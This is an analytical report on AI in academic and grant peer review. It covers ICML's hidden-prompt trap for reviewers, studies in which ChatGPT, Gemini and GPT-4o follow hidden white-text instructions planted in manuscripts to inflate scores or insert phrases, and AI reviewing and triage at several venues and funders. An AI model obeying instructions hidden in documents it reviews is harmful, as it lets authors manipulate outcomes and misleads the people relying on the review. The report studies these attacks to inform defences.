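The ICML trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the conservative policy. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under that policy (22.5%) admitted using a language model. These percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of reviews and the second is a share of reviewers. About 63% of ICML's reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the conservative policy. The trap caught 506 of them, or between 4% and 5%, which is about a fifth of the share who admitted use in the survey.

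Even that comparison is rough. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught, and only a small fraction of the rest replied. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award were overrepresented, but adjusting for this barely changed the result (23.3%). People may also be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously.

Models that ignored the instruction explain little of the gap. If models followed it 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 1,000 in total, still under 2%. The gap comes mainly from how reviewers used AI. Across both policies, 74% of the reviewers who used a model had it edit or polish their own text, and 67% used it to understand the paper. A chatbot given only the reviewer's draft never receives the hidden instruction. It does receive the instruction if the reviewer uploads the paper to have a proof explained, but the planted phrases reach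 the review only if the reviewer copies the answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the output.

The trap flagged a larger share of reviews under the permissive policy, about 2.9% of roughly 34,000, but the conference punished nobody for them. A match is weaker evidence of a violation under this policy because reviewers could upload the paper and have a model polish their writing, and the phrases could have been added during that permitted editing.

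Pangram's detector gives a much higher estimate of AI use. Kim and colleagues ran it on a sample of reviews, and it classed only about half of those for papers under the conservative policy as human-written. The other half can include human text that a model only edited. Rule-breaking was probably much more common than the trap showed, but neither the detector nor the survey can measure it precisely.

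### Did banning AI change the reviews?

ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy at random, so Kim and colleagues could test whether the ban itself made a difference. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, they compared 1,686 that the organisers had switched to the conservative policy with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

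Kim and colleagues compared scores for the same paper from the two groups and found no difference, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points. This does not show that using AI is harmless, because many reviewers in both groups used it. Among reviewers whom the organisers had assigned at random, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% without it, so the policy changed whether AI was used in only about one review in eight. Any effect of AI on those reviews would be about eight times smaller in the overall average. If the policy affected scores only through the AI use that Pangram detects, AI could still have raised or lowered scores by about half a point in those reviews.

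### Is a covert trap fair?

Auer objects mainly that a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that peer review needs. He wrote on LinkedIn that conferences do not build a healthy culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects", and he would rather discuss how to use AI than prohibit it. Atito, who also found the hidden text in the organisers' copy of her own paper, calls it a "poor mechanism". She accepts that it may remove some bad reviews but thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are the most visible part of a failing system.

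*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about the ICML case, calls the trap a "sting operation" and argues that a burdensome process naturally leads people to hand work to models. The survey gives this argument some support, since reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often mentioned their workload and lack of time, and many had been unsure what was allowed. People making excuses would likely say the same, but these explanations suggest that lighter workloads and clearer rules might prevent some violations that a trap can only punish.

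Nihar Shah, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible". He reported overwhelming support from researchers, who were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. He co-authored the method and shared it with NeurIPS, so he has a stake in its reputation. But some survey respondents also praised the method, though several considered it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

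The objection about trust is weaker at ICML than at NeurIPS. ICML's reviewers had a choice of policy, and many authors were relying on a promise that nobody would give their unpublished work to a model. The organisers had announced in December 2025 that they would use automated tools to detect AI use, although they did not say which. It seems fair to catch reviewers who broke a promise they chose to make, provided the error rate is as low as the organisers calculate.

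The penalty is harder to defend because rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who wrote no review and may not have known that their colleague used AI. The published policy did warn that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own submissions rejected, so research groups had a reason to choose their reciprocal reviewer carefully. Banning the reviewer from submitting would punish only the person responsible, but it would be a weaker deterrent for someone with no plans to submit again soon.

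### The same weakness serves authors and organisers

Hidden instructions, whether planted by authors or organisers, depend on the reviewer's model following text that the reviewer cannot see. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) treat peer review as a contest between authors, reviewers and organisers, each with different incentives. They ran 5,600 experiments on NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. An author could use the technique to shift a recommendation, and an organiser could use it to mark a review as AI-generated.

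Organisers who hide instructions in papers have an easier task than authors who do so. They need the model to include only a harmless phrase, and they know exactly what to search for afterwards. They can also alter every submission, while an author can alter only their own. If a model ignores the instruction, organisers miss only one AI review, but an author has risked exposure for nothing.

How often a hidden instruction works depends on the phrase it asks the model to include. Rao and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 using instructions in white text. On average, 98.6% of reviews included a requested invented citation, but only 45% of one OpenAI model's reviews included a requested rare technical term. When a second model paraphrased the reviews, the citations survived at least 94% of the time. GPT-4o also included the requested citation in 89% of its reviews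 of 52 grant proposals, so funders could use similar instructions.

Better models would weaken both uses of hidden instructions. GPT-5.4 already resists most crude requests for a higher score. A model that also ignored harmless requests would protect reviewers who are allowed to use AI from manipulative authors, but conferences could no longer use those requests to catch reviewers who break a ban on AI. A model that reported the hidden text would warn those reviewers about it. But Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely detected the planted instructions when asked to look for them, and sometimes followed one it had detected when writing the review.

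Organisers therefore need to test current models before each conference, as ICML did. If a future trap catches fewer people, organisers cannot tell from the count alone whether reviewers have stopped pasting in AI reviews or models have stopped following the hidden instructions.

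## Conferences and journals that gave AI reviews an official role

In the second half of 2025, several venues commissioned AI reviews themselves. Agents4Science used AI scores to choose which papers a person would read. AAAI-26 added an AI review, without a score, to the human reviews. The medical journal *NEJM AI* gave its editors two AI reviews to weigh against their own assessments.

| Venue | What the models produced | What this settled without a person | What people still assessed |
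|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science | Three scored reviews of each paper | Rejection of papers averaging below 4.0 out of 6 | The 79 papers at or above 4.0 |
| AAAI-26 | One unscored review of each paper | Nothing | Every paper, with at least two human reviews |
| *NEJM AI*, fast route | Two opinions on each selected paper | Nothing | Every selected paper, through an associate editor |

### Agents4Science: AI scores as the first gate

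Agents4Science was a one-day online conference in October 2025 for research done mainly by AI systems. Every paper's first author was an AI system, and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describes how papers were chosen. The organisers received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 that were incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the remaining 253, scoring them from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or above went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

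Before the conference, they had used past ICLR papers to adjust the models' instructions so that AI scores would be closer to human ones. All three models received the same instructions but gave very different scores.

| Model | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

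Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points, more than half the width of the scale. The maximum score was 6, so if Gemini nearly always scored papers higher than the experts did, as its averages suggest, the experts gave the shortlisted papers an average of about 3.3 or less. The same papers averaged at least 4.0 from the AI reviewers. Part of this gap would appear even with unbiased models, because a shortlist of the highest-scoring papers includes some that happened to be scored too high.

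Averaging the three scores also gave the most generous model a lot of influence. A paper that got a 6 from Gemini needed an average of only 3 from the other two. The organisers could have corrected for this by comparing each model's score with its usual score. But averaging does limit what an author can gain by misleading a single model, since raising one score by three points raises the average by only one.

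The written reviews were also uneven. One AI reviewer found that a manuscript gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three found contradictions between another paper's abstract and its contents. But Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results.

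Bianchi and colleagues also scanned every submission for instructions aimed at the AI reviewers. They found such instructions in two papers and accepted neither. They do not report how the models scored those two, so it is unclear whether the attempts worked. A scan for instructions would miss a reworded abstract, which later raised AI scores for some of the conference's rejected papers.

### The papers nobody read

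Human experts at Agents4Science could catch a paper with an inflated AI score because the score would have put it on the shortlist they reviewed. They or the organisers rejected 31 of the 79 shortlisted papers. The other 174 papers fell below the threshold and got no human review. If the models undervalued a sound paper because its argument was unusual or because they received its main table scrambled, no later step would have corrected the mistake.

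The human scores also come only from papers that the models rated highly. Even if the experts had agreed with the AI reviewers on all 79, that would be very little evidence about the 174. Testing the rejections would require people to read some of the rejected papers, which outsiders can still do because the organisers published all the papers and reviews.

Who an inflated score harms depends on how the organiser sets the cut-off. With a fixed threshold, as at Agents4Science, an inflated paper wastes an expert's time but does not push another paper off the shortlist. A journal that can get only a fixed number of human reviews would have to drop an honest paper for every inflated one it let through.

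The conference was an experiment, so little depended on these decisions. But Karin Verspoor, dean of computing at RMIT University in Melbourne, called replacing human reviewers with AI "hugely problematic" in AusSMC's *'Enhanced Games' of scientific research puts AI to the test*. She agreed that AI systems are least reliable at the edge of existing knowledge. If so, original work would get undeserved low scores most often, and no human checked low scores at Agents4Science.

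### AAAI-26: an AI review without a verdict

At AAAI-26, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day, and people also assessed every paper, regardless of what its AI review contained. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated credits to cover the cost, which was less than a dollar per paper.

The system first converted each PDF to structured text, because GPT-5 had misread equations and tables in early tests when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then used both versions to examine, in five stages, the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supported the main claim), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related published work. It then drafted a review,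 compared the draft with the paper, and revised any claims it could not support.

The team paused after running the first 30% of papers through these five stages and inspected the output by hand. After the reviews were complete, a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened them for missing sections, offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. But o4-mini was not given the papers, so it could not detect a well-organised review that misdescribed the research, or one that hidden text had made too favourable.

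The AI review gave no score and no recommendation, so the organisers could not rank papers by it. AAAI told its reviewers that people alone would decide which papers advanced. In the first of two phases, senior committee members read the AI review alongside the human reviews and recommended which papers should go on to more reviewers. The human reviewers could not see the AI review at that point, so it could not influence their first reports.

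Keeping the AI review from reviewers also removed a chance to correct it. When a paper was rejected in the first phase, its authors saw the reviews only when they learned of the rejection, and its reviewers first saw the AI review then too. If GPT-5 had misread an equation, only the senior members could have noticed before deciding. Reviewers could report a faulty AI review, and organisers could regenerate or remove it, but for these papers the report would come too late to affect the decision. Authors could not answer the human reviews in that phase either, but the human reviewers could take part in a discussion.

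AAAI's instructions also describe a second AI document, a summary that a model wrote at the end of the second-phase discussion. It covered where the reviews agreed and differed, as well as the authors' responses, so authors wrote part of its source material. Only senior members and area chairs could see the summary, which they received shortly before their final recommendation, so no author or reviewer could check it.

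### How good were AAAI's AI reviews?

Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members about individual reviews. Respondents judged each review on nine criteria, using a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The table compares average answers for eight of the criteria.

| Statement about the review | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
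| Raised points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Was thorough | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Made technical errors of its own | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

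Participation in the survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Only 575 of those came from authors, although the conference had almost 23,000 papers under review, and 12 came from area chairs. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people found the AI reviews useful, but weak evidence about how area chairs used them.

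Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. An AI review can therefore affect a decision even if it gives no score. The survey did not establish whether these changes of mind were improvements.

The team also tested the system on 120 papers from the previous year's conference, into which a language model had inserted 783 faults. The full system found 63.9% of the faults, while GPT-5 with a single request found 42.9%. The full system did best on faults in correctness (76.4%) and worst on faults in significance (44.8%). Its significance stage had found 53.2% of the significance faults, so some problems that GPT-5 found did not reach the final review. Two people checked 35 of the faults and agreed that only 22 were serious enough to mention, so some of the misses were harmless. The test did not count false alarms, which matter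 to an author facing rejection.

Invented references were a minor problem. In 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the team found one citation with a real fault, a paper attributed to the wrong venue. People who left written comments more often complained that the reviews misjudged novelty and importance, focused on trivial faults or were too long.

Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts to make the system harder for authors to target. This offers limited protection, because Li and colleagues found that abstracts tuned under one set of review instructions could still raise scores under another. The AI reviews had no score, so a hidden request for acceptance could influence less, although it might still have softened the criticism. Invisible text may have reached the model, since OpenAI's documentation, which Biswas and colleagues cite, describes PDF input as both extracted text and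 page images. The team reports no test with manipulated papers, although at under a dollar per review, it could have reviewed 500 papers with and without manipulation for less than $1,000.

### NEJM AI and decisions at journals

*NEJM AI*, a medical journal published under the *New England Journal of Medicine* brand, described its process for combining human and AI review in a November 2025 editorial. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about AI in peer review, reports that the journal aims to review selected papers within seven days. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an essay by the editor-in-chief of another journal, the editors consider one opinion each from an associate editor, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

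Editors still make the final decision, but two of the three opinions come from models. If the same rewording leads both models to review a paper favourably, the editor will see two positive reports that look independent. The main protection is the associate editor's own reading, which works best if the editor forms an opinion before opening the AI reports.

*NEJM AI* published its prompts and the models' responses in an appendix, which Scalene praises. Its account mentions comparisons with human experts but no trial with manipulated manuscripts. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* also makes its prompts public, unlike AAAI. Publishing prompts lets independent researchers look for weaknesses, but it also lets authors test drafts on a close copy of the reviewer. A journal could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by keeping its prompts private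 and publishing the results of tests that outsiders designed.

Journals can also use models before review begins. *Artificial intelligence-aided assignment of journal submissions to associate editors* tests this at *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, where managing editors match each new manuscript to an editor in the right specialty. Such a tool does not judge whether a paper deserves review, so a mistake would usually cause delay and a less expert assessment. But an author who learned how the matching worked might try to steer a paper towards a sympathetic editor.

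Triage carries a greater risk. Li and colleagues cite early studies in which AI cut the human work of screening titles and abstracts by 33% to 93%. But a model that reads only the title and abstract would base its whole judgement on the text that is easiest to reword. In the Oxford experiment, titles and abstracts were only a small part of what the AI reviewers read.

According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, several companies are working on AI reviewing tools for publishers, and low-quality journals are probably already using poor ones. An editor choosing such a tool needs to know how often it rejects papers that experts would have sent to review, and how much manipulation can change its assessments.

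The rate of wrongful rejections is hard to measure even when every manuscript is honest. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts by their agreement with the journal's final decision. This measure favours the human reviews, because the editors had read them before deciding. An AI review could disagree with the decision and be right. For triage, a fairer comparison would use the judgement of experts who had seen neither the AI review nor the original outcome.

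### The case for AI review

Supporters of AI reviews point to the shortage of reviewers. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47% in 2024 and by another 61% in 2025, and the available reviewers are often inexperienced or working outside their specialty. In a survey of 11,800 researchers, 98% considered peer review essential, but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received. These figures come from a paper by the Stanford-led team that ran ICLR's experiment with AI feedback. They show that careful human review is often unavailable, so the realistic alternative to an AI review may be a rushed human one.

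Fast reviews matter to authors as well as organisers. Chris Leonard, who writes Scalene, argues that nobody should have to wait five months for an editorial decision. AAAI produced its AI reviews in less than a day, and a model can review a paper whenever it arrives. In medicine, a faster decision may also get useful results to doctors sooner.

Consistency is another reason to use AI reviewers. Human reviewers often disagree, whereas an AI reviewer can apply the same checklist to every paper and is not rushed by other deadlines. AAAI respondents' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, and some respondents saw the AI review as a safeguard against malicious reviewers. A model has no personal reason to block a rival's paper or help a friend's. But it can repeat the same mistake across papers, so consistency is an advantage only where the model's judgement is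 sound.

The best argument for AI's judgement comes from technical criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. According to the abstract, quoted in the online post *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper*, a reviewing system based on GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Isaac Kohane, the editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, expects AI to write better reviews than most current reviewers and, in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, predicts that its use at journals will accelerate rapidly.

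An editor could pass a model's technical criticisms to the authors to answer and leave people to judge the paper's importance, so these results do not require journals to let a model decide anything.

### A randomised trial of AI feedback

Organisers can also use AI to improve human reviews, and this use has the strongest experimental support. At ICLR 2025, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each selected review and the paper, then sent the reviewer private suggestions. It looked for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. It did not suggest new criticisms or see the reviewer's scores. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), and a journal version appeared in 2026.

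The team randomly divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were eligible, and 18,946 of those received feedback. Most of the other eligible reviews needed none, but 829 received none because the suggestions failed the team's automatic quality tests.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The rate was still at least 22% when the count includes reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, so the feedback clearly prompted many changes. It lengthened the average review selected for feedback by about 14 words. Revised reviews grew by 80 words, but that figure exaggerates the feedback's effect if conscientious reviewers were more likely to revise.

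Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team had chosen reviews in which the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows what the feedback could do when reviewers used it, not how much it improved the average review.

Feedback also lengthened authors' responses by 6% and reviewers' replies by 5.5% during discussions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out an increase of about three percentage points.

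This use gives authors little to manipulate, because the model assigned no score, its suggestions went only to the reviewer and the programme chairs, and the reviewer could ignore them. However, the model read the paper's text, so a hidden instruction might have led it to discourage valid criticism. Thakkar and colleagues tested whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something new and had the right format, but none of these tests measured influence from the author.

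ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-technology conferences, describes a 2026 pilot in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*. The tool flags possible problems in reviews, and comes with a warning that a review it does not flag may still be poor. In the same year, NeurIPS set up a randomised comparison between unassisted reviewing and two forms of AI assistance. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which method produced them, which avoids a weakness of AAAI's survey. The published plan covers how people work with the model and does not mention manipulated papers.

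### One weakness across every submission

Human reviewers are inconsistent, but an author rarely knows who they will be or what will sway them. When a conference uses one model, every author can target the same reviewer. Suppose a certain style of abstract sways any single reviewer 30% of the time. If three reviewers respond independently, it will sway all three less than 3% of the time. If all three reviews come from the same model, the figure could be close to 30%.

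Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. At Agents4Science, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. Some correlation is desirable, because good reviewers should agree about good papers, but the figure does not separate agreement due to the papers' merit from agreement due to shared biases. Shared biases probably account for some of it, since abstracts tuned on one model often work on others.

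Shared faults can do damage even when every author is honest. If a model undervalues a new method because the method resembles nothing in the published literature, every paper using it may be underrated. According to Scalene's summary, Giorgio Gilestro argued in *Nature* that AI can help validate routine work but cannot recognise research that questions a field's foundations. A human panel might include one reviewer who recognises the value of such work. At AAAI, at least two people could correct the model's assessment, but at Agents4Science the same fault could keep a whole line of research from human readers.

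A fault shared by all of an AI system's reviews is easier to repair than thousands of separate faults in human reviewers, provided someone finds it in time. AAAI could have corrected its system and reviewed every paper again within about a day, but no conference could retrain its human reviewers that quickly. Testing before launch is therefore more valuable for an AI reviewer than for any individual person, and skipping it does more harm.

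### Confidentiality and responsibility

Reviewers receive unpublished ideas in confidence, and NeurIPS forbids them to share anything about a submission. Using an official AI system can protect that confidence better than having reviewers paste papers into personal chatbot accounts. Under its agreement with AAAI, OpenAI kept no record of the model's inputs or outputs. NeurIPS promised that submissions to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gives authors private feedback, would not be used to train the model and that reviewers would never see the tool's comments.

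With central processing, one failure could still expose thousands of manuscripts. Web searches can also reveal a paper's main idea if the query contains it. Venues also differ on authors' consent. NeurIPS includes a paper in its reviewing experiment only if the authors agree, whereas AAAI sent every paper in full review through its system.

Organisers need records to investigate mistakes. AAAI saved the output of each stage internally, so its staff could trace a false claim back to the step that produced it. NeurIPS is logging all conversations between reviewers and the model, with random labels in place of names. These records would help establish whether a manuscript had influenced a review, but they are confidential and the organisers must protect them.

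The developer who trained the model, the conference team that wrote its instructions, and the editor who relied on the result may share the blame for a wrong decision. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, studied reviewers who had used an AI feedback tool in a live review process and recommended designs that protect human responsibility as well as expertise. Responsibility is easiest to preserve when a named person reads the paper and has enough time to disagree with the model's output.

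AAAI left decisions to people, although a senior member with a large batch of papers may have had little time to question a detailed AI review. At Agents4Science, the organisers were responsible for choosing the models and the score threshold. But for each of the 174 papers below the threshold, they could explain the result only with three AI reviews and an average score, because the process did not require anyone to read the paper.

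## AI assessment of grant proposals

Most research funders known to use AI in assessment use it to find reviewers, and some forbid reviewers to use it. At least two have let a model help reject proposals before full review. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, has published a detailed account of its system. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, agreed in October 2026 to redo its assessment after academics protested.

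### What funders allow

In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) surveyed funders' practices before describing the "la Caixa" system, which they helped to build or run. They found that the national science foundations of China and Russia, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research and the Research Council of Norway had automated systems for finding and assigning reviewers. China's foundation receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year, too many for staff to match to reviewers by hand. These systems can also avoid conflicts of interest and keep the same reviewer from assessing competing applications.

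The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Australian Research Council had by then barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, because they were concerned about factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias. A policy group of British research funders also wanted generative AI kept out of peer review, but accepted other uses if people acknowledged them. South Korea's ethics guide of September 2026 also tells assessors not to enter proposals into outside AI systems.

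UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, is more open to the idea. UKRI (2026) announced eight changes to grant assessment from October 2026, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. One is a trial in which a model will assess past applications, so that researchers can compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. UKRI will also test an early triage, but its own staff will do the sorting.

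| Funder | Use of AI in assessing proposals | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, Australian Research Council | Reviewers may not use generative AI | 2024 |
| National foundations in China and Russia, Canadian Institutes of Health Research, Research Council of Norway | Software helps to find and assign reviewers | 2024 |
| "la Caixa" Foundation | Models flag weak proposals, and two people check each flag | In live use since the 2023 call |
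| UKRI | Trial on past applications only | Announced September 2026 |
| CRANE | A model rejected half the proposals in one call | September 2026, now under reassessment |

Some of UKRI's other measures reduce the workload without requiring people or models to judge more text. In high-volume calls, it will make more use of what it calls demand management, which usually means limiting how many applications each institution can submit (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). Applicants cannot avoid this limit by rewording a proposal, but universities must then choose between their own researchers, and may have less experience of selection than the funder. UKRI will also interview applicants for higher-risk awards, which makes it harder to win on written text alone.

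### How "la Caixa" screens proposals

The foundation's biomedical programme, CaixaResearch Health, supports projects in Spain and Portugal with up to €500,000 for a single organisation or €1 million for a consortium. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in 15 to 20. About 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 applicants then go to an interview. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, a 2026 study of Swedish fellowship applications, says the foundation appears to have pioneered the use of language models to triage proposals.

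Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe three models that screen each proposal before the experts see it. The developers took language models designed for biomedical text and trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and the reviewers' scores. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class corresponded to scores below 5.54 and the top class to scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class.

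The models look for statistical similarities between a new proposal and old ones that have already been scored, rather than applying explicit criteria. The developers withhold personal and institutional details, which reduces the risk of favouring famous names but also removes relevant evidence. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, the project leader and team make up 25% of a proposal's score, so the models have little direct evidence about a quarter of the score they predict.

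Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read every flagged proposal. If either reasonably doubts the flag, the proposal goes to full review. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues connect this step to EU data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The method depends on a long and consistent record of past decisions. The foundation could not use it for its innovation programme, which had too few past proposals and had changed their format and criteria too much. A new funder, or one running a call for the first time, would also lack such a record.

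### How often the filter was wrong

In 2022, the foundation ran the filter alongside normal review, so experts assessed every proposal regardless of the models' output. In 2023, it let the filter remove proposals. The last row comes from an online summary of *Nature*'s *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which covers another round.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Returned to review by people | Removed |
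|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 | 63 |
| Round reported by *Nature* | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 | 76 |

The 2022 trial suggests that the models can recognise proposals that reviewers will score poorly. About 15% of proposals normally reach the interview stage, so 116 chosen at random would have included about 17 that did. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one, but that project went on to win a grant. All three models had flagged it and both human checkers had agreed to remove it, so in a live round it would have been removed.

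One lost project among 86 removals is a rate of about 1.2%. Because this estimate rests on a single error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%, and the upper figure is close to the programme's overall success rate. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that flagged proposals are weaker on average than it does for any particular error rate.

The human check also looks less protective than its design suggests. The checkers had agreed to remove the only flagged project that won funding. During the trial they also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and recommended removing one that later received a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that the examples show the importance of the checkers' role. The examples do show why somebody needs to catch the models' mistakes, but none of the 65 flagged proposals that the checkers returned to review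 over the two rounds won funding.

Both funded projects that the checkers would have removed differed greatly from the programme's usual winners. Full reviewers had disagreed about the flagged one because some thought its impact would be too local. The models are less likely to recognise a good proposal if it is unusual, and a quick human reading may not correct the mistake. At a workshop after the trial, the checkers said that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal might prejudice them against it.

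The foundation replied that wrongly returning a weak proposal does far less harm than wrongly removing a good one, so checkers should return any proposal they are unsure about. It decided against hiding the flags because the checkers would then have to assess each proposal in full. It could have mixed in more unflagged proposals without identifying them, to measure how often checkers reject good ones, but that would have taken more of the checkers' time, which the system was meant to save.

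Some checkers questioned whether the savings justified the effort, since the filter removed only about 13% of proposals in 2023 and two people had to look at each flagged proposal before it was removed. These checkers suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation refused because about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature and it considered the interviews essential. A lottery would have left applicants with no reason to tune their text beyond what they needed to pass the screening.

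### What applicants learn

The 2025 rules tell applicants that an AI model flags proposals with a very low chance of selection and that two experts check each flag. Applicants whose proposals fail receive an email and cannot appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had called the lack of an appeal their major concern, especially because the checkers read quickly and have an incentive to agree with the model.

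The 2025 rules said that rejection in the content check would not prevent anyone from applying in later rounds. But the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) barred the leaders of proposals rejected in that check from leading a proposal in the next round, and its *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026) repeats the rule for 2027. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, the content check for the 2026 call still combined an algorithm with two human evaluators.

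The foundation also bars applicants who score poorly in full review, but only after three or four experts have assessed their work. Applicants removed by the filter have had two brief readings, and anyone removed by mistake now loses a second year as well.

Better explanations would help rejected applicants, and the developers have built charts showing which sections of a proposal raised or lowered its predicted score. Ideally, they would like to tell applicants which changes to the text would reverse a flag. Applicants could use that advice to fix a vague work plan, but they could also use it to imitate the wording of a good one without improving the plan itself. The risk is modest while applicants get feedback only once a year, but it would grow if the foundation let them test drafts.

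### Triage hides its own mistakes

The foundation discovered the lost project only because the 2022 trial let every proposal continue. The 63 proposals that the live filter removed in 2023 received no expert scores or interviews, so nobody can say whether any of them would have won a grant. The foundation can now detect only the opposite error, in which the filter passes a weak proposal and reviewers reject it.

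These one-sided results can make a filter look better than it is. When proposals returned by the checkers keep failing, the funder may conclude that the models were right and the checkers too cautious, even though those results don't cover the proposals the checkers agreed to remove. If the funder then asks the checkers to return fewer proposals, it may lose more good projects without seeing any evidence of it.

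Retraining can make the problem worse. The foundation retrains its models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include ones that earlier versions of the filter removed. If the system wrongly removed a good proposal, the next version could learn from it to reject similar work. The researchers rely on human experts to curate these data, but the available experts are the ones who approved the removals.

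Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe the kind of project most at risk. A researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset, agreed measure of success or partner. A competitor who proposes to study an English-language system has all three. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing projects for their readiness, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Their example concerns human panels, but a model trained on those panels' scores would probably learn the same preference, and could apply it before any panel could make an exception.

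### CRANE rejects half its proposals unread

CRANE, a network supported by UKRI, used an AI model to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics criticised UKRI. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the process and reassess every application.

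This was a failure of oversight by the people running the call, and critics objected to the lack of human review, not to manipulation by applicants. But the arrangement would also have given applicants an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the assessment, because a misleading proposal only had to get past a model to stay in the competition.

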